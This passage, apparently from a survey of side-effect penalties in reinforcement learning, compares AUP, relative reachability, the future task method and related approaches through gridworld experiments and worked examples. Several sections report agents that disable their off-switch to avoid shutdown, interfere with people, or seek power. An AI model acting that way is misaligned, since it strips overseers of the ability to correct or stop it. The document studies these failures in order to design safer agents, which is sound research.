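The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The side effect subtracts 2 from a performance score that the agent never observes. An agent that reaches the goal but causes the side effect scores −1, worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. In Correction, the best possible score is 0 because the agent cannot reach the goal before the shutdown.

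The researchers used the settings already described, with γ at 0.996, λ at 0.67 and 30 new random auxiliary rewards for each trial. These rewards contained no information about crates, people or switches.

They compared seven agents. Standard is an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty. Model-free AUP learns its Q-values from experience and compares each action with a single no-op. The other five know exactly how the environment works, plan nine steps ahead, and use inaction rollouts over those nine steps. Of these, the one named AUP uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes both gains and losses. Three variants each change one of those choices. Starting state AUP and Inaction AUP use the baselines they are named after, and Decrease AUP penalizes only losses. The last agent uses relative reachability, with the inaction baseline, a penalty on losses only and a λ of 0.2, to match the earlier work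 on that method.

A pass means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
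| Inaction AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Standard took the direct route in the Options and Damage gridworlds, wedging the crate and hitting the person. It had no penalty, so it passed Offset and Interference, which test for harm that a penalty can cause. Every agent with a penalty passed Options and Damage, so the choice of baseline made no difference for this kind of damage.

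### What the variants show

Model-free AUP failed Correction because, as the arithmetic predicts, disabling the switch immediately looked almost the same as waiting one step and then disabling it. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and with λ that high it never went to the goal in any gridworld. Full AUP passed with the same auxiliary Q-values and the same λ, but it also had a perfect model to simulate its own shutdown. Turner and colleagues found that the length of the rollouts mattered little, provided they were long enough to include the relevant events.

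Starting state AUP blocked the pallet to keep it from moving further from where it began. It also disabled the off-switch, and Turner and colleagues again attribute this to delayed effects. Inaction AUP accepted shutdown but put the rescued vase back on the belt. Decrease AUP failed only Correction, because staying on reduced none of its abilities. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on losses, so its penalty would give an agent little reason to accept shutdown.

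Relative reachability failed Offset, as did the variant with the same baseline, and it failed Correction, as did the variant with the same deviation measure. Turner and colleagues concluded that relative reachability would probably pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If they are right, the experiment supports those two design choices and the rollouts, but gives no reason to prefer random reward functions to reachable states.

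Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues gave similar results. They combined each baseline with each deviation measure, tuned the penalty weight separately for every combination, and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both behaved well in Sushi, in a version of the vase rescue, and in a world much like Options. A third measure, based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, failed in the Options-like world with every baseline. Pushing the crate in any direction made the baseline state unreachable, so a recoverable push and a disastrous one both received the maximum penalty.

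They also found an exception to offsetting. One version of relative reachability measures only whether the agent can reach a state, not how long it takes. The agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so if this version counts only losses, the rescue has no penalty and there is nothing to offset. They could not test the stepwise baseline with the off-switch because their method of computing rollouts did not work in that gridworld. Neither paper therefore tested Turner and colleagues' prediction about relative reachability in Correction.

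*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarizing both papers, notes that the teams wrote their code separately and got similar results, with one exception. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone when the baseline was the starting state, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents didn't disable the switch because doing so was irreversible.

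Agreement between two implementations makes a programming error less likely, but the tests are very small. The Correction gridworld has about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. The researchers also built or chose each gridworld to expose a flaw they already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these behaviors a bare minimum for an agent that is both safe and useful, and acknowledge there may be other bad incentives nobody has considered.

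### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent can safely stand still in all five gridworlds, but not when it is driving a car on a highway. Suppose that one missed correction would put the car off the road. The auxiliary objectives are worth 10 in total if the agent steers carefully, 9 if it steers but spills coffee, and 1 after a crash. Doing nothing leads to the crash, so the AUP penalty before scaling is 9 for careful steering, 8 for steering with a spill, and 0 for crashing. An agent minimizing this penalty would prefer the spill to careful driving, and the crash to both. If only losses count, all three penalties are zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid the spill. Krakovna and colleagues described this last problem in their own method, using the example of a car on a winding road.

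Rollouts don't help. If the crash takes several steps to happen, the simulation in which the agent steers once and then does nothing ends in the same crash as the one in which it does nothing from the start, so the penalty is close to zero whatever the agent does first. Lindner and colleagues describe the same flaw with an agent that jumps, where the rollout allows it to take off but not to plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy, rather than inaction, after the first action.

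*Attainable Utility Preservation* attributes the problem to how "doing nothing" is defined in the rollout, and defends the stepwise comparison itself. The rollout could use a better default, such as following the road, but that default is specific to driving, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. Turner suggested training a less capable policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing the agent with that.

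Researchers disagree about whether the default has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it does, and they consider the lack of safe defaults for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties there. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that the baseline represents what happens by default, even if that is bad, and is used to filter out events the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the literature as using the baseline to measure impact rather than to judge how well an agent performs. That view is reasonable for the sushi, which the person would have eaten anyway, but much less convincing for a car that would crash only because the agent is driving it. Going back to the start of the episode does not always help, since the agent may have taken over driving from a person when the car was already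 moving.

Some recent methods let the designer choose the comparison, as Overman and Bayati do with their cautious alternative. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either specifies or takes from an existing policy. For a car, the reference could be a driver that people already trust. This makes the comparison sensible, but the designer has to supply a competent policy for each kind of task, while AUP was appealing because it required so little from the designer.

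Even with a better default, an agent might give up an option it never meant to use, just to reduce its penalties. Suppose the widget robot has to walk past the painting machine, and every step changes how soon it could start painting. If it could lock itself out of painting for an hour at a small penalty, the later steps would change that ability less, and its total penalty might be lower. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces this behavior to the Q-values, which assume optimal action for each auxiliary objective, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step, so a different baseline would not prevent it.

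### When every action changes everything

Chaotic processes such as the weather make any baseline hard to use. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. Partly because of this breakfast, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed who governs, but in an election that close, many other trivial things could have done the same. Armstrong and Levinstein think the choice of breakfast should not count as high impact.

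Lindner and colleagues argue that existing penalties would count effects like this, for harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The designer then has no good value of λ to choose. The agent in the earlier example earns 1 for smashing through a vase and 0.95 for walking round it, with scaled penalties of 0.30 and 0.04. Suppose that chaotic effects raise those penalties to 0.60 and 0.58. The agent now prefers walking to smashing only when λ is above 2.5, but once λ is above about 1.67, both actions earn less than zero and it does nothing. Below that value it smashes the vase, so no value of λ makes it walk round.

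How badly this affects AUP depends on what the agent can predict. Q-values average over outcomes, so most of the chaotic differences cancel if the agent can't predict how the weather will change. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly noted that their own measure works better when the AI can't foresee chaotic details. This protection weakens as agents get better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues expect the most capable predictors to have the strongest incentive to do nothing, but they reject limiting prediction because an agent needs it to foresee real side effects. The effect on AUP also depends on which actions set off the chaos. An agent that rarely fires a weapon loses little if firing it carries a huge penalty, but it can't do its job if every movement carries one.

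Describing the world in less detail helps only partly. Chaotic effects can also change coarse features, such as whether it rains, and an advanced agent might replace the designer's description with a more detailed one of its own.

Lindner and colleagues would rather change the baseline, following Armstrong and Levinstein's preference for probabilities. Current methods compare the agent's actions with one particular alternative history. They propose comparing the probability of each outcome given the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, averaged over all disturbances the agent did not cause. For example, if an election is a coin toss whichever breakfast the agent chooses, the choice has no impact. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

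However, Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper concludes that an agent's effects need comparing with what would have happened on the particular occasion, which is the kind of single history that Lindner and colleagues want to average away. In its example, a person enters a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when they come in, or break the vase itself when they don't. In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same episode with the same random numbers to see whether the person was going to come in. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

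## Why random objectives can protect an unknown one, and what they miss

In the gridworlds, the AUP agent kept the crate out of the corner even though its auxiliary rewards were random. Turner and colleagues explain this with the hypothesis that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. If so, penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue random objectives can also protect the one the designer cares about.

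The hypothesis is that optimal values correlate across reward functions. If one state is worth more than another under one reward function, it is probably worth more under a second too, even if the two functions reward quite different things. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave two intuitive reasons. An agent that dies can achieve nothing, whatever its goal, and an agent that becomes faster can probably achieve most things better.

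In 2019 Turner had experimental evidence for the hypothesis but no formal explanation, and later wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to look for one. The paper shows, roughly, that when an agent must choose between two separate sets of outcomes, most goals favor the larger set. An action that closes off the larger set is therefore bad for most goals.

### Five random rewards

Turner and colleagues normally used 30 auxiliary rewards, but also tried fewer with the model-free version of AUP. In Options, the gridworld with the crate, about five were enough.

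They argue that this would be surprising if the optimal values of different rewards were unrelated. A random reward would then help only if it happened to resemble a rule against side effects, and a designer would have to generate an enormous number of rewards before finding one that did. If five are enough, a typical random reward must already be sensitive to what happens to the crate.

As a simplified example, suppose that wedging the crate puts half of the world's states out of reach. A patient agent that can stand still will pursue any auxiliary reward by going to the best state it can reach and staying there. Since the rewards are random, each one's best state has an even chance of being in the lost half. The chance that the best states for all five rewards remain reachable is therefore 1 in 32. None of the five has to be about crates, because losing half the states puts the best one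 out of reach for about half of all goals.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the result suggests only that wedging the crate changes many attainable utilities, not that it lowers them all. The gridworlds also have only dozens of states. According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Options had significantly more states than the other gridworlds, and performance fell most there when the agent had fewer auxiliary rewards.

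That pattern could mean that random rewards work by sampling which states the agent can still reach. If so, a world with billions of states might need far more random rewards, although a later test in such a world succeeded with just one. In the calculation above, the chance of detecting a loss depends on the share of states that the agent loses, not on the total number of states. But the penalty may be smaller in a larger world, which is more likely to contain a second-best state that is nearly as good.

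### What a way back guarantees

Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that an easily undone change can have only a limited effect on how well an agent can achieve any goal. If the agent can get between two states in at most k steps each way, the states' optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), because an agent in either state can always go to the other first.

With γ at 0.996, a state can be worth at most 250. If the agent can undo a change in ten steps and redo it in ten, γᵏ is about 0.961 and the limit is 0.039/0.004, or about 9.8. The change therefore lowers the value the agent can reach for any goal by less than 4% of the maximum, including for the true reward, which nobody has written down. The limit weakens as undoing the change takes longer, rising to about 83 for 100 steps and 245 for 1,000.

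The proof depends on several conditions:

- **The agent must be certain of completing the trip.** If the way back works only nine times in ten, and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the possible loss over ten steps rises from 9.8 to about 34.
- **Every reward must lie between 0 and 1.** For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit doubles.
- **Rewards must depend only on the current state.** If the true reward depends on whether a crate has ever fallen, the state has to record the fall, and then the agent can't return to the earlier state by picking the crate up.

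The last condition is easy to meet in a gridworld, where putting a crate back restores the state exactly. But a real robot that puts a crate back has used some battery and scuffed the floor. The theorem applies only if the designer's description of the world leaves out such differences, so the designer has to decide which ones to ignore.

The limit offers no protection against an irreversible change, because k is then infinite, γᵏ is zero, and the limit is 250, the whole range of possible values. Turner and colleagues note that an agent could cap its effect on the true reward by always staying able to return to its starting state, but that this is often impossible. In Options, the agent can't return to that state once it pushes the crate. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that AUP will penalize a permanent change heavily, or at all.

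Half of the proof still holds when an action can't be undone, and that half supports the correlation hypothesis. Because an agent standing by a vase can smash it in one step, the state with the vase intact is worth at least 0.996 times as much as the state with it broken, for any reward function between 0 and 1. Leaving the vase alone therefore lowers the value of any goal by at most 1, out of a maximum of 250, whereas smashing it could lower the value by as much as 250. If the world otherwise stands still, any large change in value from an irreversible action is a loss for every goal, though the theorem doesn't establish how much each one loses.

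*Attainable Utility Preservation* also derives a lower limit on the expected penalty when rewards are drawn at random. The expected penalty is at least as large as the change in the agent's power, which is roughly its average attainable utility over all the rewards the designer might have drawn. This is because gains and losses can cancel in an average but not in a sum of absolute changes. In the earlier example with three auxiliary objectives, walking round the vase lowered average attainable utility by 0.13, while the average absolute change was 0.27. If the designer draws enough rewards, an action that destroys much of the agent's general ability will therefore be penalised, but an action that destroys a single precious thing might not be.

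### Toxic waste and harmless waste

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its production rate. It can choose among several reactions with different waste products, some harmless, such as oxygen, and some toxic. To limit the system's impact, the designer penalizes the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The system then prefers a reaction that produces a lot of product and little waste, even if that waste is mostly poison and another reaction gives off only harmless gas. Adjusting the penalty weight λ doesn't help, because the plant stands idle if λ is high and may release the poison if λ is low.

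That penalty measures mass, not attainable utility, but random rewards can fail in the same way. Suppose two equally productive reactions each permanently fill a pond, one with toxic waste and the other with harmless waste. Each random reward draws its values for the two ponds from the same distribution. If the ponds also affect the system's future options equally, the expected penalties for the two reactions are equal. Adding more random rewards only brings the measured penalties closer together.

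Toxic waste often affects the system's options. If it corrodes the pipes, the system can make fewer products, and many random objectives become harder to achieve. The penalty then reflects the damage to the plant's equipment. It would be just as large if the corrosive waste were harmless to people, and it wouldn't apply to a poison that didn't damage the equipment.

Random rewards don't track benefits either. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its other work. People would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Lindner and colleagues concede that such good surprises may be unlikely. Missing a benefit is also a less serious failure for a safeguard than allowing a harm, because the world stays as it was.

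### The locked storeroom

Random rewards may barely reflect a change that matters greatly to people. For example, a robot might work in a storeroom where the staff keep emergency medicine. The robot can be in any of 100 places and the door is either open or locked, so there are 200 states. The robot comes and goes through a hatch that is too small for a person. Locking the door lets it finish its task one step sooner, but the key will snap and nobody will be able to open the door again.

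Each auxiliary reward gives every state a random number between 0 and 1. If we ignore travel time, the robot's attainable utility is 250 times the highest number among the states it can reach. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average:

| | Door open | Door locked for good |
|---|---|---|
| States the robot can reach | 200 | 100 |
| Average best reward | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Average attainable utility | 248.8 | 247.5 |
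| Value of "staff can get the medicine" | 250 | 0 |

If the robot locks the door, half of the random objectives lose nothing, and the average loss is about 1.2, or 0.5%. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.0033. The robot locks the door because finishing one step sooner, for a reward of 1, gains up to 0.004, which is more than the penalty.

As the correlation hypothesis predicts, locking the door lowers both the average attainable utility and the value of access to the medicine, but the first falls by 0.5% and the second by 100%. Raising λ would make the robot leave the door open in this example. But the loss from locking the door is about the same size as the largest change that one easily reversed step can cause, so a much higher λ would also discourage ordinary movement. If the robot's description of the world left out the door, the random rewards would not reflect the change at all.

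The staff lose access here, but the robot can still go everywhere. AUP measures only what the agent could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that the method protects as "the agent's own options". *Be Considerate* (2021) makes the same point and instead uses value functions that can belong to other agents with different abilities.

Filan objected on AXRP that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table, not because the robot can't. Turner replied that a designer knows what actions a robot can take, whereas a person's possible actions are hard to list or measure. He also argued that the robot's abilities can stand in for people's. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing once corrected, their losses are limited. In the storeroom, for instance, the staff could tell the robot to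 pass the medicine out through the hatch.

Turner acknowledged that the match is imperfect, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. The argument also requires the robot to obey. Turner agreed with Filan that AUP is useful only if the agent is already corrigible to some degree. AUP helps somewhat with this by penalizing an agent for avoiding shutdown, but Turner would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible.

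Auxiliary values can also miss damage far from the agent. In a discussion of the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues, Turner conceded that a robot's large impact on something a mile away might not show up in any of its auxiliary values. Unlike a crate pushed into a corner, which soon gets in the robot's way, solvent poured down a drain ends up in a river the robot may never go near. In a 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner expected the method to have trouble in domains where the agent has no body, since its effects may be on the other side of the world.

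### A bucket beside the pool

The chemical plant and the storeroom suggest that an impact measure needs some information about what people value. Stuart Armstrong (2019) argued in *Reversible changes* that every impact measure needs this. In his example, a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and taking it would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The water's salts differ slightly from the pool's. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the water comes from a dead husband's last bath, nobody can restore it.

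The robot sometimes has to kick the bucket, and only people's preferences determine when. Armstrong points out that almost any action could do great and irreversible harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

Turner replied that AUP is not meant to infer what people would regard as a small change. Kicking the bucket disturbs most attainable utilities, so a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around it, and Turner saw no real risk in that. On this view, the penalty is meant to keep the agent from taking power away from people. If it does, they can still get the agent to do what they want, without anyone having to decide which molecules matter.

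Krakovna thought the talk of molecules was a distraction. She restated the objection: a measure with no information about human preferences may give the same penalty for kicking over the bucket whether or not the water is precious to someone. Turner called her summary "very cogent" but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure has to accomplish. Losing precious water is tolerable if the measure only has to stop an agent from seizing power, but it is harder to dismiss if the aim is to avoid side effects in general, as it was in the gridworlds.

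Another commenter, Michael Cohen, argued that AUP might distinguish the buckets without any information about people. For most utility functions, the water is only a means to something else, so the loss from spilling it is roughly the resources needed to replace it. A mixture that is hard to replace would then carry a larger penalty than one that is easy to replace, and a mixture with few uses would affect fewer objectives. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way in practice. If it does, it handles the industrial water well, but not the bath water, which has almost no use except to one person.

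In a separate interview, Krakovna told AXRP (2021) that a measure independent of human values probably can't be useful, a point she credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Filan had given the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather all over the world a year later. Nobody would want to count that as a side effect, but they would want to count a hurricane that an AI deliberately sent into a major city, and physical difference alone does not distinguish the two cases.

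Krakovna doesn't think the impact measure has to be independent of values. A designer can include preferences in the description of the world or in the weights on different objectives. In comments on Armstrong's post, she suggested inferring some of these preferences from the starting state. Armstrong agreed that partial information could be enough, because people with very different values can still agree about what counts as low impact. Krakovna was less sure that this would be easier than learning human values in general, but she thought a separate impact term might make the reward function easier to interpret.

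Even random rewards depend on some human judgment, because someone has to choose what they are about. Filan gave the example of a gas, which can be described by the position of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure. Rewards for particular arrangements of molecules would be poor guides to anything people care about. In response, Turner proposed giving the auxiliary rewards the same format as the primary reward, which would probably refer to objects. The designer would then be specifying what kinds of things matter, but not which of them matter most.

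Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a few auxiliary rewards somewhat relevant to the task might work better than random ones when an agent sees only part of its world. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q-functions from all three jobs as auxiliary objectives for a more ambitious fourth. The penalty would cover anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the widget equipment, without a separate rule for each kind of damage. Lindner and colleagues agree that well-chosen value functions could separate good effects from bad ones, but the designer might specify those wrongly too. An earlier job that involved letting staff into the storeroom would make the robot reluctant to lock the door, but a designer who thought to include that job would already know that access mattered.

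## Reachable states, future tasks and other people's goals

With random auxiliary rewards, the storeroom robot locked the staff away from their medicine because losing half its states reduced what it could attain by only 0.5%. Without knowing anything about medicine, a designer can give that loss far more weight by treating every state of the world as a separate objective. Relative reachability and the future task method both do this. Other methods measure what people can still do rather than what the robot can do.

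### One objective for every state

Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

Here N is the number of steps the trip takes. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, γ if y is one step away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss over all |S| states:

Penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(baseline state; y) − R(current state; y), 0)

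The "max" discards gains, so only losses count.

If we again ignore travel time, locking the storeroom door for good reduces the states the robot can reach from 200 to 100, so the penalty is 100/200, or 0.5 out of a possible 1. Losing half the states hardly reduces what the robot can get from a random reward, which usually has a second-best state nearly as good as its best, but an objective of being in one particular state has no second best. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the weighted penalty is 0.1, far more than the 0.004 the robot gains by finishing early, so it leaves the door open.

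The agent would get the same penalty for breaking a cracked mug that nobody wants, because permanently fixing any yes-or-no feature that varies independently of the others puts half of all states out of reach. Later losses also count for less. Breaking a second mug removes half of the remaining states, so a stepwise penalty for it is 0.25, and for a third mug 0.125. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. Their measure does, but by this arithmetic breaking a hundred vases scores only about twice as much as breaking one. They suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would bring back some of the information about preferences that the method was meant to do without.

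An agent can also have a large impact without losing access to anything. Naiff and Goel argue that gaining power undermines reachability measures, since a powerful enough agent can change a great deal and still reach its old goals.

In the gridworld where a crate blocks the way, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for each move. On a scale where 1 means taking the safe route and 0 means wedging the crate in the corner, agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline, and an agent without a penalty scored 0. They tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. The result therefore shows how well the penalty can work at a good weight, but a designer without access to that measure might not find such a weight.

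The method needs the reachability of every state from every state, so a full table for |S| states has |S|² entries. The storeroom's table has 40,000. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states and quadruples the table, so a world with 20 such features has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Learning the table also takes a lot of computation, because a newly discovered move may shorten the route between any two states that it connects. AUP with 30 random rewards needs only 30 numbers for each state and action. Krakovna and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

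### A bonus for later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper asks why side effects matter in the first place, and answers that someone may want the agent to do another task in the same surroundings. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible, but so is setting fire to the kitchen. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state treats the two alike. The fire rules out many more later tasks, so the future task method rewards the agent for the tasks it could still complete:

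Bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s, and β is the weight on the bonus. Each task is to reach one state, so Vᵢ is the reachability of that state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. The next task could also be the current one with a corrected reward.

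This bonus rewards the agent for keeping things available, including things that other people are about to use, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

A sushi restaurant with only two states shows how the incentive to interfere arises. The dish is either on the belt or eaten. By default the person eats it after one step, but the agent can prevent this for as long as it likes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, β of 1 and both states equally likely as later goals, the agent collects a total bonus of 0.545 if it lets the person eat and 0.95 if it doesn't. At this discount factor, changing the task probabilities removes the incentive only if the task that needs an eaten dish is at least ten times as likely as the one that needs an uneaten dish.

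The method removes the incentive with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. For each later task, the agent imagines two copies of itself. One starts from the present state and the other from the state that the baseline policy would have produced by now. The task counts only once both copies have reached the goal:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N is the number of steps to the goal from the present state s, and N′ is the number from the baseline state s′. If the second copy can never reach the goal, N′ is infinite and the task adds nothing to the bonus. In the restaurant, the second copy starts after the person has eaten, so the task that needs an uneaten dish adds nothing from then on. The total bonus is still 0.545 for letting the person eat, but only 0.5 for keeping the dish.

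Krakovna and colleagues prove that this always works in a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. No policy there can collect a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. The larger of N and N′ is at least N′, so the value of a task is at most γ^N′, which is what an agent following the baseline would get for it. Summing this bound over all tasks and steps gives the theorem.

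The theorem covers only the bonus, so an agent may still take the sushi if its task reward gives it a reason to. In the deterministic case, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so gains in ability don't affect it. If shutdown leaves the second copy unable to reach anything, no task counts towards the bonus, which is then zero whether or not the agent disables its off-switch.

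The proof fails when events are random. Suppose a later task needs the vase from the earlier example, which the person knocks over on 10% of occasions. The method draws the two copies' histories separately, so if the agent lets the person in, both copies have an intact vase with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent shuts the person out, its own vase is safe and the probability rises to 0.9, so the method rewards interfering. Giving both copies the same random events, as a simulator can, would remove this advantage.

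The experiments used the sushi restaurant and four worlds in which nothing changes unless the agent acts. In one, a vase stands on the shortest route. Another has the familiar crate. In the remaining two, the agent collects coins, which then disappear, and can reach them faster by pushing two or three crates against walls where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of harmful events per episode:

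| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Crate stuck | Two crates, with coins | Three crates, with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Later tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Later tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
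| Later tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

As with the omelette, the bonus for returning to the start failed whenever the task required something irreversible. The exact future task method with a baseline avoided every harmful event, but it ran out of memory with three crates. A small neural network that estimates the distance from any state to any goal could handle that world, and it reduced stuck crates by about two thirds.

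The researchers did not need a hidden score to set the weight β for these agents. For the exact method, they chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, and for the network, the largest that let it earn 90%. A designer could do the same in practice.

### Counting other people's returns

Both methods measure what the agent itself could do next. The next user of the room may be shorter than the robot, or allergic to something it left behind. *Be Considerate* therefore replaces the agent's own future values with those of whoever comes after it. The designer supplies a set of value functions, each a guess at the return that others could expect from every state, along with a probability for each guess. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives

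α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where r is its ordinary reward and F(s′) summarizes how well others could do from there. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. F can be the average of the value functions or the worst of them. It can also be an average in which no value counts for more than it was worth in the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for harming others but gains nothing by helping them.

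In one experiment, six agents enter a room through different doors to play with the same doll, and each step carries a penalty of 1. An agent using the average leaves the doll close to most of the others, while one using the worst case minimizes the longest walk to it. An agent using the capped average puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others. An agent that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll by its own door.

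A set of kitchen experiments compares this approach with the future task method, here without its baseline. Each entry gives the extra steps taken by the robot, then those taken by the next cook:

| Bonus | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| The robot's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

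In Salad, closing the fridge keeps the ingredients fresh for anyone, so both bonuses work. The bonuses have different effects when the next cook's needs or abilities differ from the robot's. In Peanut, wiping the kitchen down is enough for the robot, but the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes another step. In Salt, a tall robot that considers its own future puts the salt on a shelf that the next cook struggles to reach. In Cookies, both bonuses lead the robot to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps.

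The result depends heavily on the caring coefficients. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* tests two agents that work at the same time and share the only key to a factory. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ below 1/90 (about 0.011), the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Above that threshold, the first agent spends one more step returning the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. The threshold is 1/90 because that one step saves the other agent 90. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the other go first, which swaps their scores without changing the total of −58. In another version, an agent with a high coefficient lost so much reward by carrying materials for its successor that the average reward fell.

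Giving each person a separate coefficient raises questions of fairness. In another example, a neighbor loses 20 whenever anyone walks through their garden. An agent with a coefficient of 1 for the neighbor walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

The typical failure is that the agent never finishes. Suppose γ is 0.9, every step gives a reward of −1, and α₂ is 10. The next cook has an expected return of −4 only because cooking takes a few steps. If the robot finishes now, it gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 × (−4) = −37. If it never finishes, it gets −10, which is better. *Be Considerate* proves that this cannot happen with the average when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent is able to finish, because never finishing then gives a return of minus infinity.

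The method also requires a lot of information about other people. In most of the experiments, the agent knew the next agent's value function exactly. The 2021 version mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible ways to obtain realistic value functions, but does not work out how. It also notes that different people's returns may be on very different scales. A wrong guess about what others want could lead the agent to harm them while still receiving its bonus.

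### Preserving a person's influence

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, so it doesn't require a guess about what the person wants. It is the mutual information between the person's actions A and a later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning what the person did. The original definition takes the maximum over every way the person could choose actions. Recent work often uses the person's actual behavior instead and calls the result effective empowerment. Someone who picks at random among four doors to four rooms has 2 bits of effective empowerment. If a robot locks two of the doors, and trying a locked door leaves the person where they were, this falls to 1.5 bits.

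Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes without recording which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which will then break. The agent's empowerment could stay the same because new reachable states replace the lost ones. Their example concerns the agent's own empowerment, but a measure of a person's empowerment can miss losses in the same way. Relative reachability would detect the loss because it tracks each state separately.

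Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When the next stretch of a program is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. They therefore trained assistants to complete only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation that a language model rated as more likely than a fixed threshold. A second language model then acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems. This simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistant than with one trained on ordinary continuations.

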